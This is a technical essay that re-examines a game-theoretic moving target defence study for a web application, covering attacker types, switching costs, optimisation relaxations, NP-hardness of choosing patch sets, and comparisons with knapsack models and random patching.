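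With several types, the defender has to consider combinations of replies, one from each type. The thief and the vandal have four combinations between them, one of which (the thief on Python and the vandal on PHP) cannot happen at any *p*. The three arsenals in the web application allow 34 × 269 × 48 = 439,008 combinations, and another type would multiply that number. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem with many types is NP-hard. A method that solved every case in a time that grew only polynomially with its size would lead to equally efficient methods for a very large family of other problems, and nobody has found such a method for any of them. The problem is hard because the defender must use one mix against every type, so improving it against one type can change what another does.

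Before DOBSS, the usual approach was to merge all the types into one artificial attacker whose every option was a combination of attacks, one for each type. DOBSS, by Paruchuri and colleagues, instead gives each type its own list of attacks. This works because the types do not affect one another's choices, so the defender's payoff is a weighted sum over types. The number of zero-or-one unknowns is then the sum of the list lengths instead of their product, which comes to 351 for the web application, one for each arsenal entry. In the worst case a solver still has to check every combination, but it seldom does, because it can discard a whole group of combinations once it has shown that none of them can beat the best answer found so far.

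Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a robot patrols a set of houses and robbers of different types choose one to rob. With two houses and fourteen robber types, DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds, while the older method of solving a separate linear program for each combination took about 1,000 seconds. With three houses, the older method could handle only seven types within the half-hour limit, but DOBSS handled all fourteen in under 10 seconds. DOBSS still slowed sharply as the games grew, and with seven houses it exceeded the limit in almost every game with more than eight types.

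The web application is much easier than that, since it has three attacker types and four configurations. If a flaw affects only one technology, an attacker's expected gain from it is its base score times the share of the time that technology runs. Among such flaws in the same technology, an attacker therefore always prefers the one with the highest base score, whatever the mix. The script kiddie and the database hacker each know two technologies and the mainstream hacker knows three, which leaves 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations to check, apart from any flaws that affect several technologies at once. Sengupta and colleagues' timings work out to under a second per game.

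### Charging for switches

The model so far assumes that switching configurations has no cost. In practice, switching databases means converting the data's structure and copying all the data, while switching languages mostly means sending traffic to a different server. Sengupta and colleagues had the experts who wrote their conversion tool assign each switch a cost from 0 to 10, to match the scale of the impact scores.

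| Move (the cost is the same in both directions) | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between PHP and Python, staying on MySQL | language | 2 |
| Between PHP and Python, staying on PostgreSQL | language | 2 |
| Between MySQL and PostgreSQL, staying on Python | database | 5 |
| Between MySQL and PostgreSQL, staying on PHP | database | 6 |
| Between Python with MySQL and PHP with PostgreSQL | both | 9 |
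| Between PHP with MySQL and Python with PostgreSQL | both | 10 |

Write *K*(*i*, *j*) for the cost of moving from configuration *i* to configuration *j*. If the defender draws a configuration afresh each period, the chance of running *i* and then *j* is *x*(*i*) × *x*(*j*), and the expected cost per period is

sum over all *i* and *j* of *K*(*i*, *j*) × *x*(*i*) × *x*(*j*).

Uniform random switching over the four configurations costs 4.25 per period. Splitting the time evenly between the two PostgreSQL configurations costs 1.

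The defender multiplies this cost by a weight, alpha, and subtracts the result from the payoff. In their 2016 report on the same model, Sengupta and colleagues explain that alpha = 0 ignores the cost and alpha = 1 treats it as equally important as security. They hope a bank would choose a low value.

The new term makes the problem harder to solve because it is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies two unknowns, and both can be fractions. A problem with such a term can have solutions that are better than everything near them but not the best overall, and a solver may need a lot of extra computation to tell these from the best one. Sengupta and colleagues replace each product *x*(*i*) × *x*(*j*) with a new unknown, *w*(*i*, *j*), and add linear conditions that the true products would satisfy. This is called a relaxation, and it is useful only if the conditions keep *w* close to the products.

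### A relaxation that charges nothing

They do not. If *w*(*i*, *i*) = *x*(*i*) for every configuration *i* and every other *w* is zero, the printed conditions become the following.

| Printed condition | With these values |
|---|---|
| Every *w*(*i*, *j*) is at least 0 | The values are *x*(*i*) and 0, so this holds |
| *w*(*i*, *j*) is at most *x*(*i*) and at most *x*(*j*) | *x*(*i*) ≤ *x*(*i*), and 0 is at most any probability |
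| All the *w*(*i*, *j*) add up to 1 | The sum is the sum of the *x*(*i*), which is 1 |
| Each row of *w* adds up to *x*(*i*) | The only non-zero entry in row *i* is *x*(*i*) |
| Each column of *w* adds up to *x*(*j*) | The only non-zero entry in column *j* is *x*(*j*) |

Every condition holds for any mix. Staying in the same configuration has no switching cost, so *K*(*i*, *i*) = 0 and the total switching cost is zero. No cost is negative, so zero is the minimum and the solver will choose a solution that reaches it. The printed program therefore returns the most secure mix at every alpha, as if switching had no cost.

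These values describe a defender who draws a configuration once and never moves again. The table *w* records how often the defender goes from each configuration to each other one, and the conditions require only that the totals match the intended mix, so this defender satisfies them. The model penalizes switching and has no term that rewards switching often, so the plan with the lowest penalty is to stay put. Adding the remaining inequality of the standard relaxation, *w*(*i*, *j*) ≥ *x*(*i*) + *x*(*j*) − 1, would not help, because the probabilities of two different configurations never add up to more than 1.

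The same substitution works in DOBSS. Its payoff also contains a product, *x*(*c*) × *n*(*t*, *a*), which Paruchuri and colleagues replace with a single unknown. Because *n* is either 0 or 1, the product is either 0 or *x*(*c*), and linear conditions can force the unknown to take the right value. When both factors are fractions, the conditions allow a range of values, and here that range includes a cost of zero.

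The published results cannot have come from the program as printed. The printed program would give the same mix at every alpha from 0 to 1. Sengupta and colleagues did find the same mix at every alpha in their first test, but this surprised them, and they put it down to luck, since the most secure mix was also the cheapest to run.

To show that its solver did respond to costs, the paper raises the cost of moving between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10. It reports that the best mix then changed to uniform random switching for alpha from 0.4 to 1.2, and to an even split between the two MySQL configurations near alpha = 2. Even the exact product cannot produce either result. With the new cost, uniform random switching costs 5.25 per period and the PostgreSQL mix costs 5. The paper's own figures also rate uniform random switching as less secure, so no alpha could make it the better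 choice. At high alpha, any single configuration beats a split between two, because staying in one configuration costs nothing.

Sengupta and colleagues also report that, in the range where their program's solution was the uniform mix, its objective was lower than that of uniform random switching. They attribute this to the approximation. But the true products, 0.0625 for every pair, satisfy all the printed conditions, so the approximation can raise the program's optimum above the exact value but cannot lower it. The code they ran probably differed from the printed program, or the solver stopped before reaching the optimum.

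A defender could fix the optimization program in two ways. The first is to keep the exact product and search a fine grid, which is practical because a mix of four configurations has only three free numbers. The second is to require a minimum amount of switching, for instance by limiting the sum of the *w*(*i*, *i*) to at most one half. The relaxation would then describe a real switching plan that changes configuration at least half the time, and the solver would look for the best such plan.

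### Deciding again each round

The 2017 version of the paper adds a program for every round after the first. By then the defender knows which configuration is running, so one of the two factors in each product is a known 0 or 1. If Python with PostgreSQL is running, the weighted cost of the next move is simply

alpha × (10 × *x*(PHP, MySQL) + 5 × *x*(Python, MySQL) + 2 × *x*(PHP, PostgreSQL)).

This is linear, so the relaxation and its flaw both disappear. The defender solves the program again after each move.

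This version's weakness is that it looks only one move ahead. In the example of the thief and the vandal, suppose that the switching cost is 4.5 after multiplying by alpha. When Python is running, the total to minimise for *p* up to 1/3 is 5(1 − *p*) + 4.5*p*, which falls from 5 to 4.83 as *p* rises to 1/3. The per-round program therefore recommends the old mix, and it does the same when PHP is running. Under that mix the defender switches in 4/9 of the rounds, which adds an average of 2 per round and brings the total to 5.33. Staying on Python permanently would give a total of 5. The program picks the worse option because it leaves out the cost of switching back. Sengupta and colleagues suggest planning over a short run of moves as future work.

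### Two configurations against four

The paper's main result is that its recommended mix has a payoff of −3.25, compared with −5 for uniform random switching, which the paper describes as the state of the art. The recommended mix splits its time evenly between PHP and Python on PostgreSQL.

Using two configurations can be safer than switching uniformly among four. An extra configuration can never hurt a defender who chooses the mix freely, because they can give it a probability of zero, but uniform random switching must use every configuration equally often. Suppose the defender in the hand-solved example adds a third configuration that also runs PHP, on a different database. It has no new flaws, but it shares its worst flaw with an old configuration. Uniform random switching now runs PHP two thirds of the time, both attackers attack PHP, and the expected loss rises from 4.2 to 5.6.

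The figure of −5 follows from the vulnerability records as they stood when the team collected them. The script kiddie and the mainstream hacker both attack CVE-2016-3477, a MySQL flaw whose impact is now 6.4. NIST's change history shows that its analysts lowered the score on 8 September 2016, just after the period the paper covers. Until then the flaw had an impact of 10 and a base score of 7.2, the same as the PHP flaw CVE-2014-0185. Each type's chosen attack therefore had an impact of 10 and worked half the time, for an expected loss of 5. Today's scores give the same total, because both types would attack the PHP flaw instead and do the same damage.

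The database hacker's part of that loss is less certain. Their chosen flaw, CVE-2015-3144, has an impact of 10 according to *CVE-2015-3144*, a tracker's copy of the NVD entry, but it is in cURL, a data-transfer library. The match to MySQL comes from MySQL Enterprise Monitor, a separate product that MySQL can run without. According to Oracle's note in NVD's *CVE-2015-3144*, the base score is 9.0 only if the monitor runs with administrator privileges, and 6.5 otherwise.

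The figure of −3.25 does not match the records because it leaves out the 2.24 that the database hacker should add. A score change cannot explain the gap this time, because NIST's history for CVE-2014-0067 shows no change to the score since the first analysis in 2014.

A likelier explanation is that the team's software failed to match PostgreSQL flaws to the PostgreSQL configurations, perhaps because of a difference in product names. If those flaws did no damage in the calculation, the database hacker would be harmless whenever MySQL was off. Always running PostgreSQL would then be the best choice, with the reported loss of 3.25. The database hacker's reported choice, a modest flaw with a base score of 4.6, would also be an arbitrary pick among attacks that were all worth nothing. The paper does not give enough detail to confirm this.

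The attacks the paper names, together with the August 2016 scores and the published arsenals, are enough to estimate the correct answer under two assumptions. The first is that CVE-2014-0067 is the database hacker's best PostgreSQL flaw. The second is that the mainstream hacker has a Python flaw as good as the PHP one, which would explain why the recommended mix splits evenly between the two languages.

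The database hacker gains 9.0 from a successful attack on MySQL and 4.6 from one on PostgreSQL. If MySQL runs at least 34% of the time, the hacker prefers to attack it, and at 34% the attack fails about two thirds of the time. The hacker then adds 0.35 × 3.38 = 1.18 to the expected loss, instead of 2.24. The other two types still attack the languages, each of which runs half the time, and still contribute 3.25.

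| Policy | PHP share | MySQL share | Reported loss | Recomputed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random switching | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Recommended mix | 50% | 0% | 3.25 | 5.49 |
| Best mix in the reconstruction | 50% | 34% | not reported | 4.43 |

On these figures, the recommended mix is worse than the uniform random switching it was meant to beat. The best mix uses all four configurations and beats uniform switching by about 11%, instead of the reported 35%.

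## Choosing the best set of fixes within the budget

Suppose the defender can repair *k* vulnerabilities before choosing how often to run each configuration. Sengupta and colleagues use exhaustive search to find the *k*-critical set, the *k* vulnerabilities whose repair helps the defender most. For each set of *k* vulnerabilities, their program removes the set from every attacker's arsenal, solves the game again for the best mix of configurations, and records the defender's payoff. It then selects the set with the highest payoff.

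The thief and the vandal from the hand-solved example make a small test case. They know four flaws between them, so a budget of one fix means solving four games, one for each possible fix.

| Flaw fixed | Defender's loss if an attacker exploits it | Best share of PHP afterwards | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Thief's PHP flaw | 10 | 1/2 | 2.10 |
| Thief's Python flaw | 3 | 0 | 3.20 |
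| Vandal's PHP flaw | 6 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Vandal's Python flaw | 8 | 0 | 1.80 |

The best option is to patch the Python flaw that the vandal can exploit. The defender can then run Python all the time, which leaves the vandal with nothing to attack and limits the thief to 3 points of damage.

Fixing the thief's PHP flaw cuts the loss by more than a third, even though neither attacker uses it under the old mix. The threat of this flaw had kept the defender from running PHP more often. A defender who patched only the flaws that attackers currently choose would miss it.

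With two fixes, the defender has six pairs to choose from. Two of them, fixing both PHP flaws or both Python flaws, reduce the loss to zero because the defender can then always run the language that has no flaws left. No real team can remove every flaw from a language, but the best choice in this game still tends to concentrate fixes on software that the defender then runs more often.

### The two published answers

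For the web application, Sengupta and colleagues ran the search with alpha, the weight on switching costs, at 0.2.

| Fixes | Critical set | Payoff | Gain over −3.25 | Gain over −3.45 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CVE-2014-0185 | −2.435 | 0.815 (25%) | 1.015 (29%) | 3 min 15 s |
| 2 | CVE-2014-0185, CVE-2015-5652 | −1.973 | 1.277 (39%) | 1.477 (43%) | 421 min 27 s |

The table has two gain columns because the paper gives no payoff for zero fixes at this alpha. Its zero-fix payoff of −3.25 leaves out switching costs, which the payoffs in the search include. The recommended mix has a switching cost of 1 per period, which at alpha 0.2 lowers the payoff by 0.2, so the comparable starting point is −3.45 if the software applied the true cost. But the program printed in the paper can reduce the switching cost to zero, and if the team's code did the same, −3.25 is the right starting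 point. Either way, the second fix adds 0.462, much less than the first.

There are three reasons not to rely on fixing two of the 287 flaws to remove around 40% of the loss, although that would be an excellent result.

- No attacker type could use either flaw once the skill rule runs the right way round. That is already clear for CVE-2014-0185. CVE-2015-5652 is a Python flaw, and the only type that knows Python has a skill of 4. The published rule therefore admits it only if its exploitability is 4 or less, and the corrected rule demands at least 6.
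- Neither fix touches a database, although the database hacker makes up 35% of the attackers and holds 269 of the 287 flaws. This fits the suspicion that the team's software treated PostgreSQL flaws as harmless, in which case the search had little reason to pick a database flaw.
- Sengupta and colleagues add that the critical sets stay the same for every alpha from 0 to 1. This looks like robustness, but a program that charges nothing for switching would produce it automatically.

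### A much shorter search

The search stopped at two fixes because the number of possible sets grows rapidly with their size. There are 287 single flaws, 41,041 pairs and 3,898,895 triples. The run for pairs took about 0.62 seconds per game. At that rate, triples would take 28 days and sets of four more than five years. Sengupta and colleagues report that the search also ran out of memory, though a search that stores only the best set so far should need little more memory than a single game.

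Most of those games do not need to be solved. Among flaws that affect only one technology, an attacker ranks them by base score, regardless of the mix. Each attacker type therefore has a fixed list of flaws for each technology it knows, for a total of seven lists across the three types.

With a budget of *k* fixes, patching a flaw matters only if it ranks in the top *k* on at least one attacker's list. If it ranks lower on every list, the other *k* − 1 fixes can't remove every flaw above it, so no attacker will reach it. That leaves at most 7*k* flaws to consider.

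| Fixes | Sets in the full search | Time | Sets in the short search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287 | 3 minutes | 7 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 41,041 | 7 hours | 91 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 3,898,895 | 28 days | 1,330 | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 276,821,545 | 5.4 years | 20,475 | 3.5 hours |

Flaws that affect several technologies don't fit into the lists, so the defender would have to keep all of them as candidates. Unless there are many such flaws, the defender can still use the method that the paper gave up on to choose three or four fixes.

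### The best pair may leave out the best single fix

Applying the best single fix and then looking for the next best would be easier still, but it can miss the best set. Sengupta and colleagues noticed in toy examples that the best set of *k* fixes is not always part of the best set of *k* + 1. They don't print an example, but in the earlier one with flaws A, B and C, C was the best single fix and the best pair was A and B.

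Choosing one fix at a time loses more if the first two flaws are equally damaging. Suppose half of the attackers can use either flaw *a* or flaw *b*, each of which causes the defender a loss of 10. The other half can use only flaw *c*, which causes a loss of 6. With one configuration and no fixes, the expected loss is again 8.

| Fixed | Loss from the first type | Loss from the second type | Expected loss |
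|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| *c* | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| *a* and *b* | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| *c*, with *a* or *b* | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The best single fix is *c* and the best pair is *a* and *b*. A defender who adds fixes one at a time starts with *c*, finds that neither remaining fix helps, and ends at 5 instead of 3.

One-at-a-time selection works well when every fix is worth less the more the defender has already fixed. Here a fix can instead become worth more. Fixing *a* is worth nothing alone but 5 once *b* is fixed, because the first attacker type is unaffected until both are fixed. The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If the defender's loss from *c* is only 0.1, one-at-a-time selection still fixes *c* first and ends with a gain of 0.05, while fixing the best pair gives a gain of 5.

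This matters less for a team whose budget renews. Suppose the team can apply one fix a week and will eventually apply all three. In the order *c*, *a*, *b*, the losses after each week's fix are 5, 5 and 0, which add up to 10. In the order *a*, *b*, *c*, they are 8, 3 and 0, which add up to 11. A team with a steady weekly allowance therefore needs to choose the order of its fixes rather than the best pair for a fixed budget.

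### Why no fast method is likely

The choice of fixes is hard even when the rest of the game is trivial. To see this, take any network of points and lines, which mathematicians call a graph, and turn it into a patching problem:

1. Make each point a vulnerability. All of them cost the same to fix, and each costs the defender 10 if an attacker exploits it.
2. Make each line an attacker type whose arsenal consists of the two vulnerabilities at its ends. All types are equally likely.
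3. Give the defender one configuration, which contains every vulnerability.

An attacker type is harmless only when the defender has fixed both of its flaws. With *m* types, each one made harmless lowers the expected loss by 10/*m*. If each flaw is a point and each attacker type is a line joining its two flaws, the best *k* fixes are therefore the *k* points with the most lines between them. Finding these points is the densest *k*-subgraph problem.

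Densest *k*-subgraph is NP-hard because it includes the clique problem, an NP-hard problem that asks whether a graph has *k* points that are all joined to one another. Any such points have *k*(*k* − 1)/2 lines between them, the most possible for *k* points. A fast method for choosing the best set of patches could therefore be used to check whether a clique exists.

The construction also shows that the number of attacker types able to use a flaw is a poor guide to which flaws to fix. Suppose four flaws form a clique, so that six attacker types each hold a different pair of them, and another seven types each hold the same popular flaw plus a private flaw of their own. Each clique flaw is held by only three types, compared with seven for the popular flaw. With four fixes, a defender who starts with the popular flaw can disarm at most three types, while fixing the clique disarms six.

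The problem is hard even when each attacker type has only two flaws in its arsenal. With one flaw each, no attacker can switch to another, so the defender can add up the expected loss from each flaw and fix the top *k*. The proof also relies on there being many attacker types. With three types and four technologies, the defender only has to choose how many flaws to fix from the top of each of the seven lists, and the number of ways to do that grows as a power of *k* instead of exponentially.

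A planner might settle for a set that is provably close to the best. For densest *k*-subgraph, Manurangsi describes the leading algorithm as guaranteeing an answer within a factor of roughly *n*^(1/4) of the optimum, where *n* is the number of points. For 287 flaws that factor is about 4, before constants, so the guarantee would be of little use to a security team. A better guarantee may well be possible. According to *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026), as of May 2026 nobody had proved that getting within even a factor of 1.001 is NP-hard.

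Manurangsi proved a much stronger limit, but the proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the theory blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave a second proof. Manurangsi's proof therefore no longer supports the stronger limit. The clique argument still holds because it does not use the hypothesis.

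This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and real instances are often easier to solve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable and Exact Relaxation for Densest k-Subgraph via Error Bounds*, report a method that balances computation and solution quality well on large graphs.

### Fixes that make things worse

A fix was at worst useless in these examples, but it can do harm when the attacker and the defender rank the flaws differently, as with the two PHP flaws earlier. Suppose a system always runs PostgreSQL, and an attacker can use two flaws in it. One is an easy information leak with a base score of 5.0 and an impact of 2.9. The other, like CVE-2014-0067, has a base score of 4.6 and an impact of 6.4. Patching the leak makes the attacker switch to the other flaw, which raises the defender's loss from 2.9 to 6.4.

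A second patch may only undo the damage done by the first. If the next flaw on the attacker's list has a base score of 4.3 and an impact of 2.9, then patching from the top of the list gives a loss of 2.9 with no fixes, 6.4 after one and 2.9 again after two.

Only a few fixes can leave the defender worse off. If no attacker type chooses a flaw under the defender's current mix, fixing it changes nobody's attack as long as the defender keeps that mix, and the defender will change the mix only to do better. With three attacker types, at most three flaws at any moment are therefore risky to fix alone, and the defender can check each one by solving the game again without it. Requiring exactly *k* fixes also does no harm in a system with hundreds of flaws, because the defender can always use a spare fix on a flaw that no attacker type chooses.

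Patching the easy leak can do harm in the model because each attacker uses only one flaw, so closing the leak can push them to the more damaging one. A real intruder may well use both. If attackers exploit every flaw they can reach, closing one never increases the loss, and the defender should patch the leak. A harmful fix is most plausible when an attacker has one goal, such as gaining any foothold, and stops looking after reaching it.

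Ties between flaws in the same technology create a related problem, because the defender can't break them in their own favour by shifting the mix slightly, as they normally would. CVSS easily produces such ties. For example, a local flaw that causes a complete outage scores 4.9 with an impact of 6.9. A remote flaw that needs one login and a moderately complex attack, and causes partial loss of confidentiality and integrity, also scores 4.9 but has an impact of 4.9. Under the usual tie-breaking convention, the attacker takes the milder flaw, so fixing the harsher one looks pointless. A cautious defender can add a thousandth of the impact score to the attacker's payoff. This makes the attacker take the harsher flaw but is too small to reorder flaws whose scores differ.

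### One program for fixes and configurations

Sengupta and colleagues planned to replace the search with a single optimisation program, in which "switch variables" would turn attacks on and off. They published no such program, so the one below is a reconstruction from their idea, and its details are not theirs.

It keeps the unknowns of the program that finds the best mix: *x*(*c*) for how often the defender runs configuration *c*, *n*(*t*, *a*) for whether attacker type *t* chooses attack *a*, and *v*(*t*) for what that type expects to gain. It adds two more:

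- *z*(*a*) is 1 if the defender fixes flaw *a*, and 0 if not.
- *L*(*t*) is the loss that the defender expects from type *t*.

Write gain(*a*) for what an attacker expects from attack *a* under the mix *x*, and loss(*a*) for what the defender expects to lose from it. Both are sums over the configurations. Let *f*(*a*) be the cost of fixing flaw *a* and *B* the budget. The solver minimises

sum over all types *t* of *P*(*t*) × *L*(*t*)

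subject to these conditions:

1. The probabilities *x*(*c*) are not negative and add up to 1.
2. Each type chooses exactly one option from its arsenal or the option of not attacking, which the defender can't remove.
3. *n*(*t*, *a*) ≤ 1 − *z*(*a*), so nobody can choose a flaw that the defender has fixed.
4. *v*(*t*) ≥ gain(*a*) − 10 × *z*(*a*), so each type does at least as well as its best unfixed flaw allows. For a fixed flaw the condition has no effect.
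5. *v*(*t*) ≤ gain(*a*) + 10 × (1 − *n*(*t*, *a*)), so the chosen attack really delivers that gain.
6. *L*(*t*) ≥ loss(*a*) − 10 × (1 − *n*(*t*, *a*)), so the chosen attack sets the loss.
7. The sum of *f*(*a*) × *z*(*a*) is at most *B*.

As in the earlier program, 10 is a large enough constant. To limit the number of fixes to *k*, the defender sets every cost to 1 and *B* to *k*.

In the example with flaws *a*, *b* and *c* and a budget of two, setting *z* to 1 for *a* and *b* makes the first attacker type stay away, so its loss is 0. The second type still chooses *c*, for a loss of 6, and the total is 3. A solver that starts by fixing *c* will not get stuck there, because it stops only after ruling out any better choice of *z*.

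For the web application, this adds 287 yes-or-no unknowns to the 351 already in the game, and it replaces millions of games with one program. The problem is still NP-hard, so the solver may not finish quickly. Condition 6 is the most likely source of trouble. Solvers discard options by first letting the yes-or-no unknowns take fractional values, and if *n* is spread thinly over many attacks, condition 6 allows a loss of almost zero, so the resulting bounds rule out very little. DOBSS avoids this by giving every product of *x* and *n* its own unknown, which adds about 1,400 unknowns here. Cutting each preference list to its first *k* + 1 flaws would help more. With three fixes, that leaves at most 28 arsenal entries and 21 candidate fixes, again setting aside flaws that affect several technologies.

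The original plan seems to have gone no further. Sengupta's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings*, reports the same two critical sets with the same computing times and describes the team as still trying to develop the single program.

### A later version with prices

Praveen Paruchuri, who helped develop DOBSS, later co-wrote *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023), which gives each fix a price and the defender a total budget. The defender doesn't know the attackers' payoffs and estimates the damage from each flaw by watching attacks.

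They prove that their version is also NP-hard, with a different proof. In their construction each attacker type can use only one flaw, so attackers can't switch to another when it is patched, and the difficulty comes entirely from fitting unequal prices into the budget. If the prices were equal, that construction could be solved by sorting. The reduction from densest *k*-subgraph shows that the general problem is hard even with equal prices.

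With one attacker type, they show that fixing the most damaging flaws first until the budget runs out is optimal for their objective. This result assumes that the attacker always does the most damage possible to the defender. If attackers follow base scores instead, the rule can fail. Suppose the defender would lose 6.4 from the attacker's first choice, 2.9 from the second and 10 from the third, and can fix only one flaw. The rule would fix the third, leaving the loss at 6.4, while fixing the first would reduce it to 2.9.

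When there are several attacker types, they choose fixes one at a time, with no guarantee of how close the result comes to the best set. They tested this on the web application data of Sengupta and colleagues. In each of 50 runs, the defender learned for 1,000 rounds, applied the fixes and played 1,000 more. Five fixes chosen this way cut the total loss, including switching costs, to 57.1% of its level without them, far better than five random fixes did.

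Their objective differs from that of the *k*-critical set, and the two can select completely different fixes. They choose fixes to improve the worst configuration, because they want the configurations to stay roughly equal and worry that the weaker ones would otherwise be wasted. Their example has one attacker type and two configurations. One flaw, with a loss of 1, affects only the first configuration. Another, with a loss of 0.5, affects both, and a third, with a loss of 0.1, affects only the second. With one fix available, their rule removes the flaw with the loss of 1.

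If the attacker gains what the defender loses, that fix doesn't reduce the defender's loss in the Stackelberg game. The loss stays at 0.5 because the shared flaw works whichever configuration is running. Fixing the shared flaw instead cuts the loss to about 0.09, because the defender can then run the second configuration ten times out of eleven and leave the first mostly unused. Viswanathan and colleagues say that their objective may not suit every setting and that the meaning of "optimal" here is contentious.

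### Patching as a knapsack

Much of the difficulty comes from attackers who switch to another flaw when one is patched. If they don't switch, choosing patches is a knapsack problem, in which you pick the items with the most total value that fit within a weight limit. *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial Bag of Tricks* (Goohs, Mier and colleagues, 2022) models patching this way. Each vulnerability has a hazard score, such as its CVSS score, and the defender removes as much total hazard as the budget allows.

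Their cost model is more realistic than a count of fixes because it includes a one-off cost for preparing and testing each patch, plus a cost for every machine that needs it. Fixing a flaw on 200 machines can then be a better use of time than fixing a slightly more severe one on three. If the defender patches either every affected machine or none, the single program above can use the same costs by setting *f*(*a*) to the one-off cost plus the cost of all the affected machines.

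The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but standard methods solve it quickly when the costs are moderate whole numbers, and Goohs and colleagues report that ordinary integer programming usually works. Their problem is this easy to solve because they assume that the attacker picks a known flaw with probability proportional to its hazard score. They also assume that if the defender has patched that flaw, the attack fails and the attacker doesn't look for another.

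For flaws *a*, *b* and *c*, with scores of 10, 10 and 6, the two models disagree about which flaw to fix if the budget allows only one. In the knapsack model, fixing *a* removes 10 of the 26 points of hazard, or 38%, and fixing *c* removes 23%. In the model where attackers respond, fixing *a* achieves nothing because everyone who would have used it uses *b* instead, while fixing *c* removes 38% of the expected loss. If the budget allows two fixes, both models choose *a* and *b*.

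So the knapsack is a reasonable model of some attackers. An automated scanner that tries one exploit on every address on the internet behaves roughly as Goohs and colleagues assume, and for a population of such scanners, each with its own exploit, adding up the hazard is correct. But the knapsack overstates the value of closing one of several equivalent openings when an attacker has picked out one organisation and will try whatever works.

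Goohs and colleagues recognise that their model of the attacker is too simple. They also find that the best patch plan can change abruptly when an intruder takes over a machine, because this exposes others to attack, and that such a change can even reverse the benefit of earlier patches.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024), gives the attacker a budget and a knapsack too. The defender chooses which flaws to patch and the attacker chooses which exploits to prepare, both using the same public scores. Each side can work out the other's best plan and improve its own by solving its knapsack again with new weights. An attacker who expects a patch on the highest-scoring flaw prepares for the next one, a defender who expects that patches the next one, and so on. Because there are finitely many plans,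 the sequence eventually repeats. The stable solution is for both sides to choose their plans at random, which protects the defender only while the attacker can't see which flaws the defender has patched.

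## Random patching as a baseline, and when hiding the choice helps

Sengupta and colleagues compared their strategy only with uniform random switching of configurations, not with random patching, in which the defender fixes *k* flaws chosen at random. Beating uniform random switching is evidence of a good mix of configurations, but it doesn't show whether the *k*-critical set is better than *k* random fixes. Viswanathan and colleagues did compare their fixes with random ones, but they chose theirs for a different objective. The model is simple enough that most of the missing comparison can be calculated.

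### What random fixes achieve

Take one configuration and one attacker, who always uses the most damaging flaw that is still open. Number the *n* flaws from the most damaging to the least, and let the defender fix *k* of them at random. Flaw *j* is the worst one left if the defender has fixed all *j* − 1 flaws above it but not flaw *j* itself. The other *k* − *j* + 1 fixes must then fall among the *n* − *j* flaws below it. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the chance that flaw *j* is the worst one left is

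C(*n* − *j*, *k* − *j* + 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

for *j* from 1 to *k* + 1.

Suppose ten flaws cause losses of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the defender can patch two. There are 45 possible pairs to choose from.

| Worst flaw left | Loss | Pairs that leave it | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw 1 | 10 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Flaw 2 | 9 | 8 | 17.8% |
| Flaw 3 | 8 | 1 | 2.2% |

Random patching gives an average loss of 9.78, compared with 10 for no fixes. Fixing the two worst flaws with the same budget reduces the loss to 8, so random patching achieves a ninth of that reduction.

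Fixing *k* of *n* flaws at random clears an average of *k*/(*n* − *k* + 1) consecutive flaws from the top of the list, while the best choice clears *k*. A defender who fixes five of the ten flaws at random therefore moves the attacker down the list by only 0.83 places on average.

Random patching works much better when attackers don't adapt. Suppose ten equally active automated scanners each have an exploit for a different one of the ten flaws. Two random fixes then remove 20% of the expected loss, and the two best fixes remove 35%. Against the single attacker who moves on to the next flaw, the figures are 2% and 20%.

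The formula also works for several attacker types, as long as there is a single configuration. For each type, *n* is still the total number of flaws and *j* is a flaw's position in that type's own arsenal. In the earlier example with flaws *a*, *b* and *c*, patching a random pair leaves an average loss of 4.33. The best pair leaves 3, and adding the best fix one at a time leaves 5. Random patching does better than the one-at-a-time method because it picks the best pair a third of the time.

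Random patching can also be worse than not patching at all. In the earlier PostgreSQL example, the attacker's preferred flaw causes a loss of 2.9, the next one 6.4 and the last one 2.9. With no patches, the attacker uses the preferred flaw and the defender loses 2.9. Patching one flaw at random raises the average loss to 4.07, because one time in three it removes the preferred flaw and the attacker switches to the one that causes a loss of 6.4.

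With several configurations there is no such simple formula, because the defender chooses a new mix after each draw, but a rough bound is enough for the web application. Leaving aside flaws that affect several technologies, the three attacker types rank their flaws in seven lists. If a pair of fixes misses the top flaw on every list, every attacker's best options stay the same and the pair gains nothing. Of the 41,041 possible pairs, 39,060 (95%) miss all seven. Since no pair gains more than the best one, random patching gains on average less than a twentieth of what the best pair does. Errors in the published arsenals change which flaws top the lists, but they would not change this conclusion much as long as there are still a few hundred flaws to choose from.

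### When the attacker can't see the fixes

All of this assumes that the attacker knows which flaws the defender has fixed. If the attacker doesn't know, choosing patches at random can be the best policy, as long as the defender sets the odds carefully.

Suppose a system has two flaws, and the defender can fix only one. The defender loses 10 if the first is exploited and 6 if the second is. The attacker gets one attempt, gains what the defender loses, and gains nothing from attacking a fixed flaw. In every case below, the attacker knows the probability that the defender fixes each flaw, but only sometimes knows which one was fixed.

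| How the defender chooses | Loss if the attacker sees the fix | Loss if the attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always fix the worse flaw | 6 | 6 |
| Toss a coin | 8 | 5 |
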